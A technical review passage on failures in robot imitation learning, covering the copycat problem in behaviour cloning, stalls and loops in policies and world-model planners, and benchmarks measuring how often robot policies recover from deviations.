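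Both sides, including Spencer and colleagues, agree that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if the expert responds to something the policy cannot observe. In the made-up example, the demonstrator knows the colour of the light, but the policy does not because its camera is unreliable. The demonstrator's last action carries information about the colour, so copying that action remains the best fit however many demonstrations there are. With a perfect camera, following the light would score 100%, and enough data would favour it over copying. For an engineer deciding whether to collect more data, knowing what the policy cannot see therefore matters more than choosing between the two names.

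### What the remedies cost

Chuang and colleagues compared several remedies on Codevilla and colleagues' driving benchmark, without the speed input. The table gives the average number of successful runs out of 100 in the training town.

| Training method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 38 | 13 |
| Image history | 67 | 34 |
| Image history, randomly masked | 70 | 36 |
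| Adversarial removal of the previous action | 58 | 31 |
| Extra weight on moments when the action changes | 74 | 42 |
| Residual action prediction | 78 | 52 |

Each method had only three training runs, and the results for a single method had standard deviations of up to 11 runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

Dropping the history prevents the policy from copying its past actions, but it also removes information about motion. A policy that sees only a single image cannot tell how fast its own car or the others are moving, and in this comparison that hurt performance far more than copying did. Random masking hides past frames during training so that the policy cannot depend on them. It made little difference here, and in Wen and colleagues' experiments it did worse than an unmasked history on five of the six tasks.

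Wen and colleagues instead try to remove only the harmful part of the history. One network compresses the observations into a short code, and a second chooses the action from that code. A third network, the adversary, is trained to predict the previous action from the code, while the first is trained to make that prediction fail. Consecutive actions are so similar that removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what predicts the next one. The adversary is therefore also given the correct next action, so the first network cannot make the adversary's predictions worse by removing information that the two actions share.

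On the one-legged Hopper, this raised the error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold, yet the average reward rose from 293 to 683. Limiting how much information the code could hold raised the reward to 1,086, still well short of the expert's 1,780. The policy behaved better despite a worse held-out score, the reverse of the copying policy's result. The method has not worked as well on camera images. In the table it does slightly worse than using an ordinary image history, and Wen and colleagues reported no significant improvement on images.

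In residual action prediction, a method from Chuang and colleagues, one network receives the past frames and learns to predict the change in the action, aₜ − aₜ₋₁, instead of the action itself. Copying the previous action would mean predicting zero, which is wrong whenever the driver does something new. A second network combines the first network's features with the current image and chooses the action. Training the second network doesn't change the first, because that could reintroduce the copying shortcut. The features lose a lot of information about the current scene, and policies that used only the history network failed in every run. Frozen frames still made the two-network policy stop in 16% of the scenes, compared with 41% for ordinary cloning, so some copying remains.

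Codevilla and colleagues had tried a milder remedy. They kept the speed input but also trained the image network to predict the speed, so that it would learn visual signs of when a car should be moving. In the new town and weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% on empty roads but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic, and some cars still failed to restart.

### Fewer stalls, more crashes

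A car that starts moving more readily has more chances to hit something. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) notes that reducing inertia failures takes more throttle, which raises speeds and makes collisions more likely, so it compares methods by the sum of the two failure rates. Codevilla and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between two policies that differed only in their random training seed. One crashed more often, while the other tended to stop even when nothing was in its way.

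The trade-off reappears in a more recent benchmark built from real traffic. In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) tested whether a planner understands driving or just extends its past motion. They kept the first second of each recorded scene and gave the car new destinations, such as a left turn where the original driver had gone straight on. A planner trained by imitation reached its destination in 51% of the original scenes but only 31% of the expanded set, even though they always chose whichever of its six predicted paths came closest to the goal. They classed 45% of the runs in the expanded set as stuck, but this category covers every run in which the car didn't arrive, crash or leave the road, so it includes cars that drove smoothly to the wrong place.

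Zhou and colleagues then added reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards for progress and penalties for collisions. The share of stuck runs fell from 45% to 1%, and arrivals rose from 31% to 50%. But collisions rose from 16% to 22%, and the share of cars that left the road tripled to 27%. The new policy also received the destination as an input, so part of its gain may be unrelated to copying.

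### When copying is the exact solution

In the cases so far, the copied input only happened to predict the right answer. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case in which it is part of the answer. They leave a large robot policy, the base, unchanged and train a small network, the residual head, to add a correction to each of its actions. An operator takes over when the robot goes wrong, and the head learns from these takeovers while the robot continues to work. Its training target is

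target correction = operator's action − base action

It seems natural to give the head the base action as an input, since that is what it has to correct. But the head's error is then

correction − (operator's action − base action) = (base action + correction) − operator's action

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that imitates the operator from scratch. Guo and colleagues prove that if the head can represent every function of its inputs, the two training problems have the same solutions for any dataset and any loss. The head can cancel the base action by copying it with the sign reversed, and it then has to produce the operator's entire action itself.

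Suppose the base policy commands a movement of 3 millimetres and the operator moves 5 instead. Adding 2 to the base action and adding 5 minus the base action both fit this takeover exactly. If the base policy later commands 8 millimetres, the first rule gives 10, which keeps the increase the base policy commanded, while the second gives 5 again.

More takeovers cannot remove this solution, because it fits every possible dataset. They could improve the head's imitation of the operator, but a small network trained on a few takeovers would then have to act alone in the states where a much larger policy had already failed.

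Guo and colleagues therefore withhold the base action and give the head only the size of the intended movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the base policy π0.5 succeeded in 57.5% of trials, and adding the head raised this to 95%. When they gave the head the base action as well, success fell to 40%, lower than with the base policy alone. In many of the failures, the gripper hovered over the target, making small movements back and forth until time ran out.

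The theorem does not fully explain why withholding the base action from the head works. The head receives the images that the base action depends on, so a large enough head could in principle reconstruct the action and cancel it. Withholding the action presumably makes this too hard for a small network. The method also helped a real robot arm plug connectors into sockets. Two hours of human takeovers raised success from 10% to 53%, while retraining the whole policy with the same amount of human effort reached 20%, though each method was tested in only 30 trials.

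## Why do policies and planners stall or repeat themselves?

A policy can get stuck even if its inputs contain no information about its past actions. Suppose it always picks the same action in the same state, and in one state that action has no effect, as when a gripper presses down on a table it already touches. The state stays the same, so the policy repeats the action until the episode ends.

### Fixed points and loops

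Let π(s) be the policy's action in state s, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the agent takes action a there. The gripper on the table is at a fixed point, a state that satisfies

f(s, π(s)) = s

A loop can also run through several states. If the policy's action in state A leads to B, and its action in B leads back to A, the agent alternates between them forever, even though each action may look reasonable by itself. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state must eventually revisit a state if the rollout never ends, and it then repeats the same sequence.

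A real robot arm never returns to exactly the same state, because its motors and cameras are noisy, but it can still get stuck. A good policy stays close to the expert's path because deviations shrink over time, and the same effect can pull a stuck arm back to the same place after every small push.

Groshev, Goldstein and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks*, found such loops in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes to marked squares and cannot pull them. They trained a network to imitate a planning program, and it solved 97% of new puzzles with one box and 87% of those with two. It failed most often by getting caught in a loop where, for instance, an agent between two boxes might move back and forth between them. The agent could see the whole board, so missing information doesn't explain the loop. Jain, Okumura and colleagues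 (2025), in *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, often saw the same oscillation between two positions in networks that steer many robots through a crowded grid.

### What randomness can and cannot do

The obvious fix is to have the policy sometimes choose actions at random. If the policy has a 5% chance of choosing an action that frees it at each step, it will take an average of 1/0.05 = 20 steps to escape, or one second for a robot that acts 20 times a second. The chance of still being stuck after 60 steps is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

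This works less well if escape takes several steps. Suppose the agent needs three particular actions in a row, each with a 5% chance, and any other action puts it back where it started. The expected wait is about 8,400 steps, or seven minutes, far longer than most robot episodes.

Random actions can also do harm. If each step in the trap has a 5% chance of escape and a 1% chance of an irreversible mistake, the mistake comes first one time in six. In Sokoban, Groshev and colleagues found that choosing actions at random, in proportion to the network's probabilities, greatly reduced looping but sometimes made the agent push a box flat against a wall, where no later move could pull it away. Jain and colleagues report a milder drawback: random choice made the networks more robust but the routes longer. They kept the deterministic choice and switched a robot to a simple hand-written rule whenever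 it revisited a recent position with the same neighbours around it.

### Dead ends

In a box-pushing puzzle, a box in the wrong corner is a dead end because no sequence of actions can still solve the puzzle. Automated planning research has separate terms for avoiding dead ends and avoiding loops. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) calls a policy safe if it never reaches a dead end, and acyclic if it never runs forever. A safe policy can still loop forever, and an acyclic one can still reach a dead end.

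Dead ends can also result from a much earlier decision. In one two-box puzzle that Groshev and colleagues describe, the agent delivered the first box to a spot where it blocked the second. The agent would have had to look more than 20 moves ahead to avoid this.

For a robot, a broken glass or a bowl that has rolled out of reach is a dead end. Rewinding the arm along its recent path may break a loop, but it will not repair the glass. If even one other policy succeeds when restarted from the same state, that state is not a dead end. In *Let It Be Simple*, at least one such restart succeeded from most of the states in which the paper's weaker variant had failed. If every policy fails, however, the state may be a dead end or the policies may share a weakness.

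### Pauses that never end

Many stalls start as pauses in the demonstrations. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) reports that the arm rests for a median of 2.8 seconds, or about 84 frames, at the start of recordings of the ball-and-basket task. A policy that sees only the current observation cannot tell whether it has waited for one frame or 80. In a typical recording, the action in 83 of those 84 frames is to stay put, so a policy that always takes the most likely action never starts. A policy that sampled actions in the recorded proportions would wait 84 frames on average before starting, about as long as the operator did.

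Real policies do not follow this arithmetic exactly. Diffusion Policy samples a sequence of actions by starting with random noise and removing it in stages, yet its arm failed to start in 106 of 110 rollouts. After Cowling cut the idle opening from every demonstration and retrained the policy, the arm failed to start in 15 of 150 rollouts. The idle frames therefore caused most of these failures, and the policy evidently gave movement a much lower probability than the recordings did.

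The number of actions a policy executes between observations may also affect whether it stalls. ACT executed 100 actions at a time, enough to get past a typical pause within a single sequence, and it succeeded in 37 of 40 rollouts when trained on 100 untrimmed demonstrations. But SmolVLA and π0.5 both executed 50 actions at a time, and only SmolVLA often failed to start (in 47% of rollouts), so the number of actions cannot be the whole explanation.

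Operators also slow down mid-task, just before a difficult grasp or insertion. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) found that policies tend to stop at the same places and stay there. In simulated two-arm tasks, 84.9% of failed rollouts contained such idling, as did 90% of those on a real connector-insertion task. The policy's actions also varied less while it idled, so sampling gives the robot fewer different actions to try when it is stuck.

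The robots in these rollouts probably faced other obstacles besides idling. When Chen and colleagues nudged the idle arms towards their starting pose, success rose by 5 to 10 percentage points in simulation and by 15 to 35 on the real task. Many idle robots had stopped before a manoeuvre they might have failed anyway.

Repeated movements can cause the same trouble as pauses. In a furniture-assembly task in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, a scripted expert lined up a table leg up to three times before grasping or inserting it. Policies that saw only two frames could not count these attempts. Some hovered and lined up the leg again and again until time ran out, even though each movement correctly copied the expert's. Three rounds of expert corrections reduced missed insertions but did not remove the cycles, since the corrections contained the same repetitions, which the policies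 still could not count.

### A planner that predicts progress while standing still

Some agents search for a good plan at every step instead of imitating a demonstrator. They use a world model, a network that predicts the result of an action. In *Stuck in Place*, Lee, Lee and Choi (2026) studied planners of this kind that push a block into the pose shown in a goal image. The planners' world models are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). An encoder compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the model predicts future embeddings instead of future images.

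A plan consists of five chunks of five actions each. The planner looks for the plan with the lowest cost

J = α₁‖ẑ₁ − z_goal‖² + … + α₅‖ẑ₅ − z_goal‖²

where ẑₖ is the predicted embedding after chunk k and αₖ is the weight on that prediction. It searches by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the plan in the direction that lowers J. It then executes the first chunk, takes a new image and plans again. Each search begins from the part of the last plan that it has not yet executed, which is known as a warm start.

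Lee and colleagues count a failure as a stall if the block moves less than 5 pixels and turns less than 5 degrees between planning steps 20 and 30. They tested 15 settings, some with the block shapes and clean images used in training and others with new shapes or altered images. In 12 of the 15, at least 96% of failures were stalls. The planner succeeded in only 53% of episodes with a T-shaped block, a shape included in the training data. During stalls with this block, the model predicted that each chunk would lower the cost by 0.030, but the true reduction was zero. The predicted reduction was larger than the median cost left at the end of successful episodes, which was 0.021.

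To find the cause, they examined 101 of these stalls, from the T-shaped block and from clean images. From each stalled state, they ran 51 simple plans in the simulator, such as moving in a straight line and then holding still, and compared each plan's true cost with the model's prediction. With the T-shaped block, the model underestimated the cost of staying put in 98% of stalls. It also overestimated the cost of the best simple plan by a median of 92%, though plans of this shape are rare in the training data, which may exaggerate the error. The search was usually not at fault, because restarting it from random plans found one with a lower predicted cost in only 5% to 11% of stalls.

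The cost function contributes too. In 45% of the stalls with the T-shaped block, no simple plan lowered even the true cost by 5%. The cost function also puts only about 3% of its weight on the result of the chunk that the planner will execute and 51% on the final prediction, so a plan can score well by leaving all its progress until later. The *VREgo* arm similarly kept planning to release its block at step 48. But equal weights did not remove the stalls, and they raised success with the T-shaped block only from 53% to 60%.

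The warm start makes the planner repeat a plan that the model wrongly predicts will work. The first chunk usually moves the pusher out and back, leaving the scene as it was. The next search starts from almost the same plan in the same state and returns a chunk that typically differs from the last by only 7% to 8%. When Lee and colleagues used a different search method, which samples many random plans and refines the best, successive chunks differed greatly and the pusher kept moving. Even so, the block stayed in place in 90% to 99% of failures, and the model still predicted progress that did not occur.

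### Breaking the planner's loop

Lee and colleagues propose Unstick, which combines fine-tuning before deployment with one of two ways to break the loop during an episode. The fine-tuning data are recordings of the planner running on separate episodes, including its stalls, and contain no expert actions or rewards.

One loop breaker is a residual memory. After each chunk, the program stores the prediction error r, which is the observed embedding minus the predicted one. When the planner later considers a similar chunk in a similar state, the memory corrects the prediction:

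corrected ẑ = ẑ + (Σ wᵢrᵢ) / max(1, Σ wᵢ)

The weight wᵢ is close to 1 for a near-identical state and action and falls towards zero as they become less alike. If a chunk has just failed to move the block, the corrected model predicts that the same chunk will fail again, so the planner is less likely to choose it. The alternative, starting every search from a random plan instead of the previous one, leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

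The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three sets of 50 episodes. The I-shaped block, the square block and the red block were not in the training data.

| Method | T-shaped block | I-shaped block | Square block | Clean images | Red block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 53 | 26 | 23 | 64 | 11 |
| Memory | 69 | 31 | 29 | 77 | 11 |
| Random restarts | 66 | 45 | 35 | 69 | 15 |
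| Fine-tuning | 68 | 35 | 31 | 66 | 13 |
| Fine-tuning and memory | 79 | 41 | 36 | 81 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning and random restarts | 76 | 50 | 43 | 69 | 9 |
| Updating the model during the episode | 85 | 48 | 37 | 84 | 9 |

The standard deviations reach 12 points, so small differences mean little. The last row is AdaJEPA, an earlier method that updates the model's weights after every chunk to adapt it to unfamiliar conditions. Across the first four columns, each version of Unstick achieves about 80% of AdaJEPA's average gain without changing any weights during the episode. Much of the benefit of adaptation can therefore come from just breaking the loop. On altered images, however, random restarts achieve only 31% of the gain, compared with 72% for the memory, which learns from those images.

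Fine-tuning alone reduced failures with the T-shaped block from 70 to 48, but the pusher still idled in 94% of the remaining 48. Adding random restarts after fine-tuning ended the idling, but the block still did not move in 76% to 92% of the failures that remained. The robot's movement is therefore a poor measure of progress on the task.

None of these methods helped with the red block, because the problem was in the encoder. A simple readout of the block's angle from the embedding explained 95% of the variation on clean images but only 49% when the block was red. Because the embedding contained much less information about the angle, the angle had little effect on the planner's choices, and the pusher kept moving without reaching the goal.

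In a maze, the cost function caused the stalls. The model predicted the cost of staying put almost exactly, but moving towards the goal did not bring the embedding closer to that of the goal image. The planner had stopped at a local minimum, where every small change of plan raises the cost. Random restarts lowered success in the maze from 79% to 71%, and by more when the moving object was lighter or more heavily damped. Stalls also made up 74% to 89% of failures on two other JEPA models. Unstick raised success on those models by at most six percentage points, so it may help in fewer settings than those where planners stall.

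### When a policy has the skill but not the next step

A robot may also stall between two steps that it can perform separately. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied two policies that carry out written instructions in simulated kitchens: a VLA and a world action model, which predicts future video frames together with its actions. On tasks with a single skill, such as opening a cabinet, the VLA succeeded in 86% of episodes and the world action model in 79%. But in longer tasks they often stopped partway, for instance after picking up a mug they were supposed to heat.

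Tao and colleagues collected 500 stalled states from failed rollouts, in which no subgoal had changed for 320 steps. They restored each state in the simulator and let the same policy continue six times with each instruction they tested. With the original instruction, 97% of the continuations made no progress within another 320 steps. When an instruction named the correct next step instead, the policy completed that step 4.6 times as often.

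The gain is 10.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 17.6), which is smaller than the ratio makes it seem. It implies a rise from about 3% to about 13%, so roughly 87% of continuations still failed to complete the next step. Tao and colleagues conclude that a stalled policy has the skill but lacks the next step, but this can fully explain only a minority of their continuations. In the others, the policy may have been unable to perform the skill from that state, even if it usually could from an ordinary start.

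However, the content of the instruction matters, and randomly varying its wording does not replace knowing the next step. On 228 of the states, paraphrasing the original instruction raised completion by only 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Naming the wrong step made success on the whole task less likely than leaving the instruction unchanged.

In practice, a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, has to supply the next step. When the model chose the instruction throughout each episode, success on 18 long tasks fell from 47.4% to 41.9%. With its help, the policy completed 28.7% of the episodes it had failed by itself, or about 15% of all episodes. Because overall success still fell, about 21% of all episodes must have changed from success to failure. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, but Tao and colleagues also saw the model redirect a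 policy that would have finished without help.

Coaching worked better as a source of training data. The world action model was fine-tuned on only the successful coached rollouts, with the coach's instructions replaced by the original task instruction. Its success rate without a coach at test time rose to 56.8%, or to 59.3% when the coach had received a text description of the scene instead of images during data collection. Fine-tuning on the same amount of data from the policy's own successes gave 51.9%, and on human demonstrations 49.4%.

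The fine-tuning changed only the part of the network that predicts video, while the part that produces actions stayed frozen. This supports the view that the policy already had many of the necessary skills. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the action part receives features from the video part, so changing the video part can also alter how the robot moves.

### Commands too small to move the arm

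In a physical robot, a sensible command can have no effect. Suppose a motor has a dead zone, meaning it ignores any command to turn by less than half a degree, and the policy outputs a command to turn 0.3 degrees. The joint does not move, the next image looks the same, and the policy outputs the same command again. *STEP* (Li, Cong and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of deadlock on a low-cost arm that had to put a cube on a plate or stack it on another cube. As the gripper approached its target, the actions stopped changing and became too weak to overcome friction and the motors' dead zones.

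One faster version of Diffusion Policy starts from a prediction based on the current observation and previous actions, instead of from random noise. When successive actions become nearly identical, the program adds noise to this starting point. Without this noise, the policy never succeeded in either of the two tasks. With a moderate amount, it succeeded in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the task and the number of denoising stages. With too much, the success rate fell back to zero.

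Friction alone cannot explain the deadlock, because an ordinary Diffusion Policy, which starts from fresh noise each time, succeeded in every trial on the same arm with eight denoising stages. The warm start removed this variation, leaving a deterministic computation that could return the same weak command whenever the scene stayed the same. The planner in *Stuck in Place* reached its fixed point in much the same way.

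### Stalls in familiar states

A planner can stall without an outside change such as new lighting or a new object. With the T-shaped block and clean images, at least 97% of the failures that Lee and colleagues recorded were stalls. The planner could still have moved the pusher and block into an unusual arrangement by itself. Its actions were unusual, in that between 89% and 99% of its chunks ended close to where they began, compared with 3% of the expert's.

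The arm that never leaves its rest pose is a clearer case of a policy getting stuck in a familiar state, since that pose is in the training data. Collecting more recordings that start with the arm idle in the same way would make the pose more familiar without showing the policy when to move. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliar images could miss this failure, but one that measures progress on the task could detect it.

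## How often do current robot policies recover without help?

Standard benchmarks start every rollout from a clean scene and record only whether the robot finished the task. If rollouts that stay on course always succeed, the success rate is

success = (1 − d) + d × r

where d is the share of rollouts that go off course and r is the share of those that recover. Suppose one policy goes off course in 2% of rollouts and never recovers, while another does so in 10% and recovers four times out of five. Both succeed in 98% of rollouts. If a bump to the arm sends both off course in half of all rollouts, the first policy succeeds in 50% and the second in 90%. Measuring r directly requires starting the policy in a state where something has already gone wrong.

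### Rebuilding a state in the middle of a task

RoboRecover, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 2,000 states, half in RoboTwin, a simulator with a two-armed robot, and half in LIBERO, which has a single arm. On each platform, 800 states are for developing recovery methods and 200 are for testing. The benchmark recreates each state by replaying recorded actions, which must bring the robot's hand and the objects to within 2 millimetres of their original positions. The policy under test then takes over with the original instruction, an empty history and a full allowance of steps.

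Three annotators labelled each state in two ways. The stage is the part of the task that the robot must resume: approach, contact, move or place. The deviation type is what went wrong:

- wrong target: the robot is dealing with the wrong object or place
- wrong pose: the robot and the object are badly positioned relative to each other
- stage rollback: the robot has lost its grip or other progress
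- scene change: the robot has altered the scene so that its earlier course no longer works

Nine of the 16 possible combinations occur in the test sets.

All the RoboTwin states come from failed rollouts of four policies. Policies fail too rarely on LIBERO to supply enough such states, so only 42 of its 200 test states came from failed rollouts. Another 127 came from adding random noise to the hand's movements during the first 150 steps, and a human operator steered the robot into the other 31. The LIBERO results therefore mostly measure recovery from outside disturbances, not from drift caused by the policy's own actions.

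Li and colleagues tested six policies on each platform. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Platform | Policy | Normal starts | Deviation states |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | UnifoLM | 98.8 | 48.0 |
| LIBERO | Cosmos-Policy | 97.8 | 52.1 |
| LIBERO | Fast-WAM | 96.8 | 54.0 |
| LIBERO | π0.5 | 94.2 | 64.4 |
| LIBERO | Being-H0.5 | 91.7 | 46.8 |
| LIBERO | π0 | 85.2 | 37.8 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VA | 83.8 | 59.5 |
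| RoboTwin | Fast-WAM | 81.0 | 49.3 |
| RoboTwin | LingBot-VLA | 64.3 | 43.2 |
| RoboTwin | X-VLA | 54.3 | 49.8 |
| RoboTwin | SmolVLA | 42.7 | 33.0 |
| RoboTwin | π0.5 | 34.5 | 32.6 |

On LIBERO, every policy succeeds in at least 85% of trials from normal starts, but none recovers in more than 64.4% of recovery trials. UnifoLM has the highest success rate from normal starts (98.83%) but ranks fourth in recovery (48.00%), while π0.5 ranks fourth from normal starts and first in recovery. The 95% confidence intervals for the recovery rates are about ±5 to 7 percentage points, so π0.5 clearly recovers more often than UnifoLM, but many of the differences between other policies are unclear.

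The drop on RoboTwin is often smaller, and for π0.5 it is negligible. The absolute rates mean little because Li and colleagues filtered the states by difficulty. They had four policies try each candidate state five times and kept only states with between 2 and 18 successes in the 20 trials. This removed states from which the policies nearly always or nearly never recovered, which pushes the average rates towards the middle.

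Policies also differ in what they can recover from. When the robot was badly positioned while approaching an object, LingBot-VA recovered in 86% of trials and Fast-WAM in 50%. When it was badly positioned while placing the object, LingBot-VA recovered in 22% and Fast-WAM in 65%. A policy's overall recovery rate therefore depends on how often each situation appears in the test.

### Are policies worst at escaping their own failures?

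The finding that policies seldom recover from their own failures comes from RoboTwin. The table compares each of the four source policies with the least and most successful of the other five policies on the same states.

| Policy that created the states | Number of states | Its own recovery rate | Worst alternative | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 24 | 18% | 40% | 58% |
| LingBot-VLA | 37 | 20% | 49% | 70% |
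| SmolVLA | 83 | 17% | 32% | 61% |
| π0.5 | 56 | 15% | 32% | 67% |

Picking the best alternative after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, but even the worst alternative did nearly twice as well as the source policy, or better.

A more serious problem is that every state comes from a rollout that the source policy failed. Imagine a policy that has a 90% chance of recovering from half of the deviation states it enters and a 10% chance from the other half, for an average of 50%. If we keep only the states from which it failed once, nine in ten will be hard ones, and its success rate on a second attempt will be

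0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 18%

A second policy that is equally capable, but whose hard states are distributed independently of the first policy's, would recover from 50% of the selected states. Two equally capable policies can therefore show a gap like the one in the table because of selection alone.

The annotators discarded any deviation from which the source policy later recovered, so the 15% to 20% figure is not the recovery rate across all of a policy's own deviations. Some failures may also come from tasks that the policy handles badly from any starting state, since π0.5 succeeds from only about a third of normal RoboTwin starts.

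The low recovery rate shows that the failures are repeatable. The policies failed again in over 80% of second attempts, even with their history cleared and their step count reset. With an even chance of recovery from each state, they would have failed about half the time.

In the group results, X-VLA succeeded in 54% of trials that started from states created by other policies rather than by its own failures, the same as from normal starts. SmolVLA succeeded in 44% (43% from normal starts) and π0.5 in 39% (35%), but LingBot-VLA succeeded in only 49%, compared with 64% from normal starts. Starting mid-task in a strange state therefore did not lower the success rate of three of the four policies, although the filter had removed the hardest states and part of the task was sometimes already done.

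The LIBERO results cover too few failure states to confirm or contradict the RoboTwin pattern. π0 and π0.5 each recovered about 30% of the time from their own failures (16 and 12 states), while the best alternatives recovered 70% and 92% of the time. Being-H0.5 recovered 64% of the time from its own nine failure states and UnifoLM 72% of the time from its own five, both close to the 80% that the best alternative reached in each group.

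Many of the selected states can be escaped, though seldom by the policy that entered them. Fast-WAM and LingBot-VA, which were not used in the filtering, recovered from between 32% and 70% of the states in each RoboTwin group. A human operator also completed the task from 82% of 50 LIBERO states. But the filter kept only states from which some policy had succeeded, so we cannot infer from these results what share of all failures can be escaped.

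### How far back does the problem start?

Li and colleagues also restarted the policy from earlier points, which gives a rough measure of how serious the deviation is. π0.5 succeeded in 64.4% of trials from the LIBERO deviation states, 74.0% when restarted 30 steps earlier (1.5 seconds, at 20 steps a second), and 94.2% when restarted from the beginning of the task. So in many of the remaining failures, the problem probably began more than 30 steps before the deviation point. The annotators had marked the point where the failure became lasting, not the first unusual movement.

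The restart in the simulator undoes everything from those 30 steps. A dropped bowl returns to the gripper and a tipped pot stands up again. A physical robot cannot reset its surroundings this way, so the gain is an optimistic estimate of what it would achieve by backing up.

The other intervention leaves the scene unchanged and lets a second copy of π0.5 act for the first 30 steps before the original takes over again. Li and colleagues trained this copy on successful recoveries from training states where π0.5 recovered in less than 40% of trials and another policy recovered in more than 60%. Recovery rose to 71.2%, which suggests that in some states the policy needs only a brief correction to resume the task.

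Both interventions succeeded slightly more often when a monitor triggered them. The monitor is a vision-language model fine-tuned to distinguish images from before and after a deviation. π0.5 acted by itself until the first alarm, which started either the 30-step restart or the correction. Success reached 77.0% with the restart and 75.5% with the correction, though gains of three or four points could be due to chance. Because monitoring began only once the robot was already off course, these results do not show whether the monitor would raise false alarms during normal work.

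### Do other tests agree?

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) forces the same error on every policy instead of collecting natural failures. Its benchmark, FRBench, lets a policy begin normally, disturbs it at a set moment, confirms that something has gone wrong, and then lets it continue. In the main simulated test, the gripper stays open for about a second when it should grasp. This error reduced π0.5's success rate over ten RoboTwin tasks from 27.4% to 15.0% in clean scenes, and from 33.6% to 15.4% in scenes with random variations.

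These averages make recovery look more common than it was. Success on two of the tasks, opening a laptop and pressing a stapler, barely changed or even rose, presumably because they depend little on a firm grasp. On the other eight, average success in clean scenes fell from 20% to 3.5%.

The same base model, π0.5, did better after Liufu and colleagues fine-tuned it on successes, failures and corrections. It then succeeded in 37.0% of clean and 43.0% of varied rollouts despite the forced error. The size of the gain is uncertain because all 20 of the new policy's task scores are multiples of 10, which suggests 10 rollouts per task rather than the stated 50. The training data also included the kind of error used in the test, so recovery from an unfamiliar kind of error remains untested.

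In some trials on a real two-armed robot, a person caused one disturbance, such as moving an object or forcing it to slip. The original π0.5 succeeded in 25% of undisturbed trials and 20% of disturbed ones, a difference of two trials in 40. Because the policy succeeded so rarely even without disturbances, the test could hardly have shown a large drop.

In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) recorded recoveries during ordinary rollouts on a real, low-cost arm. They trained four policies on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as packing snacks into a box, and ran 320 trials. They counted a recovery when a policy returned to a valid state after an error and continued the task without help.

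| Policy | Successful trials out of 80 | Recoveries / opportunities | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 45 | 8 / 26 | 30.8% |
| Wall-X | 41 | 8 / 39 | 20.5% |
| ACT | 27 | 2 / 31 | 6.5% |
| SmolVLA | 26 | 1 / 31 | 3.2% |

Altogether, the policies recovered 19 times in 127 opportunities, or 15%. Eleven of those recoveries were in the packing task, and only one was in colour sorting, which had 39 opportunities. The rates depend on what the researchers counted as an opportunity, since there were 181 failed trials but only 127 opportunities. Yu and Qiu also found repetitive, unproductive movement in 91% to 100% of each policy's failed trials. Unstable grasps were about as common, so the repetition may often have been repeated failed grasps.

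*CARE* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FSR-Bench, which combines natural and artificial errors. Xiao and colleagues measured how far grippers and objects were out of place when several ordinary policies failed. For each test, they drew a new displacement from the resulting distribution, applied it in the simulator, and let the physics run before the policy took over. This produces many new states that resemble real failures but don't replay them. Of the 36 scenarios, 21 are easy, such as a missed grasp. The other 15 are hard, such as a tipped object or an occupied target, and need several corrective steps or both arms.

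A policy passes a trial if it restores a state from which the task can continue, even if it doesn't finish the task. Xiao and colleagues also trained every policy on 50 corrective examples for each type of recovery. Before they added their own recovery method, π0 still passed only 38.8% of the easy trials and 15.8% of the hard ones, and the other two policies did worse.

The table compares these results for policies running without an added recovery method. It also includes a figure from *Back to the Familiar Future* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which injected failures into LIBERO tasks.

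| Test | Cause of the deviation | What the policy must do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, RoboTwin | Its own earlier failure | Finish the task | 15–20% |
| Li and colleagues, RoboTwin | Another policy's failure | Finish the task | 32–70% |
| Li and colleagues, LIBERO | Mostly added noise | Finish the task | 38–64% |
| Shin and colleagues, LIBERO | Injected failure | Finish the task | 56% |
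| Liufu and colleagues, RoboTwin | Gripper held open | Finish the task | 15% |
| Yu and Qiu, real arm | Errors in ordinary rollouts | Resume the task | 3–31% |
| Xiao and colleagues, easy | Displacement modelled on failures | Restore a workable state | 22–39% |
| Xiao and colleagues, hard | Displacement modelled on failures | Restore a workable state | 3–16% |

Recovery is unreliable in all the tests, but its rate varies widely. For versions of π0.5 alone, it ranges from 15% on FRBench to 64% on LIBERO. How policies compare also depends on the test, as SmolVLA and π0.5 recover equally often on RoboTwin but at very different rates on the real arm. Much of the variation comes from how researchers choose the states they test recovery from. At the extreme, 97% of continuations from the stalled states that Tao and colleagues collected made no further progress. A policy's recovery rate therefore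 applies only to the set of states used to measure it.

*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher recovery rates for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was not trained on demonstrations of the tasks. The model controlled robots by writing numerical commands across 12 sets of tasks. It recovered from 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. These rates are not comparable with RoboRecover's because they include the brief mistakes that RoboRecover discards, and because the same model judged whether each action had failed.

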